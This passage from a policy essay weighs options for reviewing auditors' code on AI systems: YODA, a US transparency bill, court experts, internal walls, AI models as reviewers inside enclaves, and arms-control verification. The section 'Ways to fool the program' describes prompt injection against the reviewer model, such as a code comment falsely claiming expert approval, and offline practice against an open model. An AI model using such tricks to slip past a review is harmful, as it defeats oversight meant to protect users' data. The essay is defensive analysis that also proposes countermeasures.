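Independent review wasn't quick, with a median wait of 253 days for the ten trials. The three from YODA took almost 17 months, and for more than half of that time the data wasn't ready. The review itself takes less time. *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*, a study with data on Vivli, reports an average review time of two to three months there. YODA approved 431 requests in about ten years, or fewer than one a week. A developer that agreed to ten requests a week would need a reviewer that could handle about twelve times YODA's volume.

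YODA hides the researcher's name from the company but shows it the question, and later publishes the approved proposal. An AI auditor needs nearly the reverse, because a developer may have good security reasons to know who the auditor is but shouldn't learn what the auditor suspects. YODA is good evidence that a company can manage without a veto, but since the company sees the question, it doesn't show that a reviewer can keep one secret. YODA's data agreement also forbids use in litigation, which would rule out the three writers.

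### Agencies, court experts and internal walls

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give the decision to US government agencies. Under the 2023 version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), the National Science Foundation would judge whether a proposal is scientifically sound and which data it needs. The Federal Trade Commission would set the privacy and security rules. The company could appeal on only three grounds:

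- It can't supply the data.
- Supplying the data would seriously weaken its security or its users' privacy.
- The commission's safeguards are too weak.

A company could not appeal on the grounds that the data is embarrassing or valuable to competitors, although the commission would check each paper for trade secrets before publication. No court could review the agencies' decision to approve or reject a project. If the company still withheld the data, the researcher could sue to get it.

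That would remove most of the company's power to refuse. The company would still learn the question, because it has to know about a project to appeal. The 2023 text also excludes private messages and covers only platforms where people mainly interact with other users' posts, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot's logs. Its rules for reviewing proposals set no deadline, which is worrying given how long applicants have waited for the authorities that decide under the EU's Digital Services Act.

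Senators Coons and Cassidy reintroduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025, and it went to a committee. The National Science Foundation would still approve the proposals, according to *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

During a lawsuit, a judge can appoint an expert. Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets both sides question that expert, and in most civil cases the judge decides how they split the fee. The 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts who could read Microsoft's source code. The government's side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, those two chose the third, and Microsoft paid. A committee like this could have read the three writers' searches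 and told Anthropic only that the searches were harmless.

The easiest reviewer to arrange is a separate team inside the developer, whose members may not discuss audit code with anyone who trains, sells or defends the model. They already know the company's secrets and can start the same day. But the auditor can't check whether they follow that rule. US prosecutors use similar "filter teams" to remove confidential conversations between lawyers and clients from seized material before investigators see it. In the 1991 case against Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler, the filter team let some of these conversations through to investigators. A federal appeals court cited that failure in 2006, when it refused to let the government's own team sort a company's documents.

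An auditor could test an internal wall with decoys. It could submit a request about dangerous advice on a rare allergy, without any reason to suspect a problem, and ask the public chatbot about several allergies before and after. If only the answers about that allergy improve within days, someone has probably leaked the request. A developer could avoid detection by waiting longer to change the answers.

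| Reviewer | Chosen by | Paid by | What the developer learns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University project like YODA | The university | The company | The question, but not who asked it | Months |
| Agencies under the 2023 bill | The government | Mainly taxpayers | The project and the data it needs | No deadline |
| Court expert | The judge | The parties | Whatever the judge allows | Depends on the case |
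| Internal team | The developer | The developer | Only the decision, if the wall holds | Days |

### Experts without conflicts of interest

OpenMined doubts that suitable intermediaries are easy to find. In its example, an auditor needs data from a hospital and a bank. An organization that understood both well enough to protect their data would probably work in health care or banking itself, so it might have a conflict of interest. Each additional data owner makes the search harder. OpenMined prefers a secure enclave in which each owner keeps a veto.

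That objection applies to organizations that store several parties' data. A code reviewer needn't store the data and has to satisfy only two sides. Some experts also don't sell the product in question. YODA's reviewers understand clinical trials but don't make drugs, and the Microsoft case suggests that two sides can agree on software experts too.

The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the request. Checking the search for the three books requires understanding ten lines of Python. Recognizing a program that calculates a secret total also requires the developer's list of secrets. Judging whether a summary of a model's internal activity would help a rival build a similar model is much harder. Most people who can do so work for an AI developer, have worked for one, or might want to. OpenMined's objection is strongest for requests of this last kind.

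Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors that would suit reviewers too. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

YODA doesn't have that financial independence. Its partner companies pay all its costs, and they can leave. Medtronic, its first partner, stopped offering its data in 2015 because nobody had requested any since January 2014, but a developer that paid its reviewer this way could leave because it disliked the reviewer's decisions.

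A compulsory levy would prevent this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies on US stock exchanges, gets most of its funding from fees that US law requires public companies and brokers to pay, so no single company can cut off its funding. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, and its fees could also pay for code reviewers.

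### A program as the reviewer

The reviewer could be a program, which has no prospect of a job at an AI company to bias its review, and an enclave can erase everything the program has read. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) argues that a capable AI model could act as a trusted third party.

Shumailov and colleagues return to the puzzle of the two millionaires. Both millionaires agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is larger, and rules that the inputs must be whole numbers of limited size and the only permitted answers are "first" and "second". The model must keep no memory of what it read. Cryptography can already solve this puzzle without an AI model, but a model can also handle questions that nobody can define exactly, such as whether a program requests information about a person's health. Shumailov and colleagues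 mention that the two sides could let the trusted party decide, within limits, which queries to run, a power that a neutral reviewer would need.

Auditor in a box, a prototype released in 2026, implements the idea. It runs a language model that anyone can download inside an enclave on Tinfoil's platform. Both sides first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the outputs and every step in between. Each step is either Python code or a prompt for the model.

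In one of its examples, a fictional AI company called OpenBrain wants to check customers' chats for misuse. Alice, a customer, wants to be sure that it checks for nothing else. The plan works like this:

1. Alice's chats and OpenBrain's question go into the enclave.
2. The model compares the question with a published monitoring policy and marks it valid or invalid. A question about making biological weapons might pass, while one about Alice's political party would not.
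3. If the question is valid, the model applies it to the chats.
4. Ordinary code scans the answer for personal details and enforces a minimum group size, so that a result can't single out one person.
5. A final check compares the answer with the policy, and OpenBrain sees the answer only if it passes.

In an audit, the auditor would take OpenBrain's place and the developer would take Alice's. The policy might allow questions about dangerous advice on fifty subjects and forbid questions about named people or anything on the developer's list of secrets. The medicine request could then pass without anyone at the developer reading it. The developer would know the fifty permitted subjects but not which one the auditor had chosen.

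A neutral reviewer checks what a program is for, which allow-list redaction can't do. For instance, a good model might detect that the SECRET trick doesn't match a request's stated purpose.

The model will sometimes reject a proper question. The side that asked can then appeal by correcting the question or supplying more context, and the model reconsiders inside the enclave. A public log records every rejection, appeal and outcome. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a short note about what changed, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Someone trying one wording after another would leave many failures in the log, whereas an honest auditor would leave only an occasional entry.

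Those few words could reveal what the auditor is investigating. In the medicine case, an entry that said "removed the name of an experiment" would give the developer a strong clue. For audits, choosing each entry from a fixed list would be safer. With eight possible reasons, an entry carries at most three bits of information.

The prototype is basic. It runs its example plans from start to finish, but its designers are still looking for people with real problems to try it on.

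### Ways to fool the program

The program's worst weakness is that it uses an open model, so a dishonest auditor can download the same model and practice attacks on it. The usual attack is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads. For example, the auditor might write in a comment in the audit code that a privacy expert has already approved the code.

Suppose one such trick in 10,000 works. An attacker who tried ten in the enclave would have about a 0.1% chance of success, and the log would record the rejections. If the attacker first tried 50,000 on a private copy, the chance of finding at least one that works would be 99.3%, and the log would then show only a single approved request.

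Software could delete the comments and rename the variables before the model reads the code, though an attacker could still hide instructions in the text that a program searches for. Keeping the model secret would make it harder for an attacker to practice against it, but one side might then suspect that the model favored the other. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also point out that a full attestation requires sharing the software and often the model, which favors open models.

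Another option is a panel of five models from auditors in five countries, with a majority needed for approval. If a trick fools each model 10% of the time and the models fail independently, it fools a majority less than 1% of the time. They probably wouldn't fail independently, because a trick that works on one language model often works on others.

A model with no memory of earlier requests can't detect when two averages together reveal one user's data. The enclave should therefore give it a list of all previously approved requests, including those from other auditors, with each new request.

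A model can also reveal secrets when it explains a decision. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system similar to the one Shumailov and colleagues proposed. They found that running a model in an enclave isn't enough, because its answers can repeat or paraphrase what it read. They trained the model to resist repeating secrets and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. A reviewer that returns only "approve" or "refuse" can leak much less, but auditors need reasons to fix their code, so a fixed set of reasons is again a sensible compromise.

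Both sides also have to trust the hardware. Duddu and He assume that the chip manufacturer is honest and leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism for keeping data in their memory confidential, and that erasing it could require switching the chips off and on again.

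The most ordinary difficulty is agreeing on the policy. A developer that can no longer veto individual requests can still refuse to sign, or insist on wording so narrow that most requests fail. If the policy permits questions about "physical harm to users", the developer might argue that bad advice about medication causes no harm unless someone follows it. Before signing, the two sides could test the policy on a few hundred invented requests and discuss every decision that surprises either of them. This would take time, but they could reuse the policy, and arguing about a general policy reveals far less than arguing about "brief_b".

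A human reviewer should still check some of the program's work, and could read every appeal and a random fifth of the approved requests. An auditor who got one dishonest program past the model would then have a 20% chance of being caught, which should deter anyone who would lose all access as a result. The prototype's designers also want a human evaluator to choose the questions and return regularly to check that the program is still connected to the company's real systems.

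### When two states don't trust any reviewer

Rival governments may one day agree to limit their most powerful AI systems and want to check each other's compliance. The US and Chinese governments would each be unlikely to accept a reviewer based in the other's country, for example at Yale or in Beijing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks on whether the models, data and code a state declares have the properties it promised. For example, a model might have to score below an agreed level on a test of how much it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The states could run some checks on small groups of computers that both guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running evaluation code that both sides have verified, either in an enclave or in a data center that both trust.

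Under these proposals, the state being inspected reads the inspector's code, as in developer review, but each side can examine everything and neither can change the code alone. Inspectors would therefore need either tests that still work when the other side knows them or a separate encrypted file for the test questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure methods for basic evaluations as nearly solved in theory, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. A government that suspects the chip's manufacturer of working for the other side has little reason to trust the chip's attestation.

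Arms inspectors have a similar problem with physical instruments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors bring equipment from a list that the member states have approved. At the point of entry, the host country may check each item against its approved description and exclude any that doesn't match. It can't exclude an approved instrument on the grounds of what inspectors might find with it. States could likewise approve a library of audit programs in advance, so that at inspection time the host would only check that each program's hash matches the approved one.

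The convention also has rules for "managed access" during a challenge inspection, which one member can demand if it suspects another of a violation. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty. AI agreements could copy this duty, so that a developer who refused to let a program search its chat logs would have to propose another way to answer the auditor's question. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, though, so these rules haven't had a real test.

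Researchers who study how to verify nuclear disarmament have gone further, because a measurement of a warhead could reveal its design. The host has to certify that the measuring device won't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to confirm that its readings are genuine. Either side could tamper with the device if left alone with it. Britain and Norway developed a device that shows only a green or a red light, so the inspectors never see the measurement.

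One safeguard is to build several identical devices, use some and take others apart. If the host has secretly altered two of ten devices, inspectors who dismantle five at random have a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. Software is easier to inspect because both sides can study perfect copies of a program for as long as they like, but they would still need something like this random selection for the chips.

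Baker and colleagues point out that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would help only if the violation had consequences, as a financial dispute between the United States and China shows. US law requires the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US exchanges, but for years China kept it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could force Chinese companies off US exchanges if this continued.

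On August 26, 2022, the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB said that it had sole discretion over which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities, and that its staff could see complete audit files, keep the information they needed and interview the auditors. The Chinese securities regulator, however, said that the two sides would coordinate their plans in advance, that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews.

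Chinese officials may have learned a lot about what the PCAOB's inspectors were looking for, but they don't seem to have steered the inspectors toward the best audits. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. China had accepted the inspections because its companies could otherwise have lost access to American investors. An AI developer might need a similar reason to accept a reviewer it couldn't overrule, such as the risk of losing the right to sell its models in a large market.
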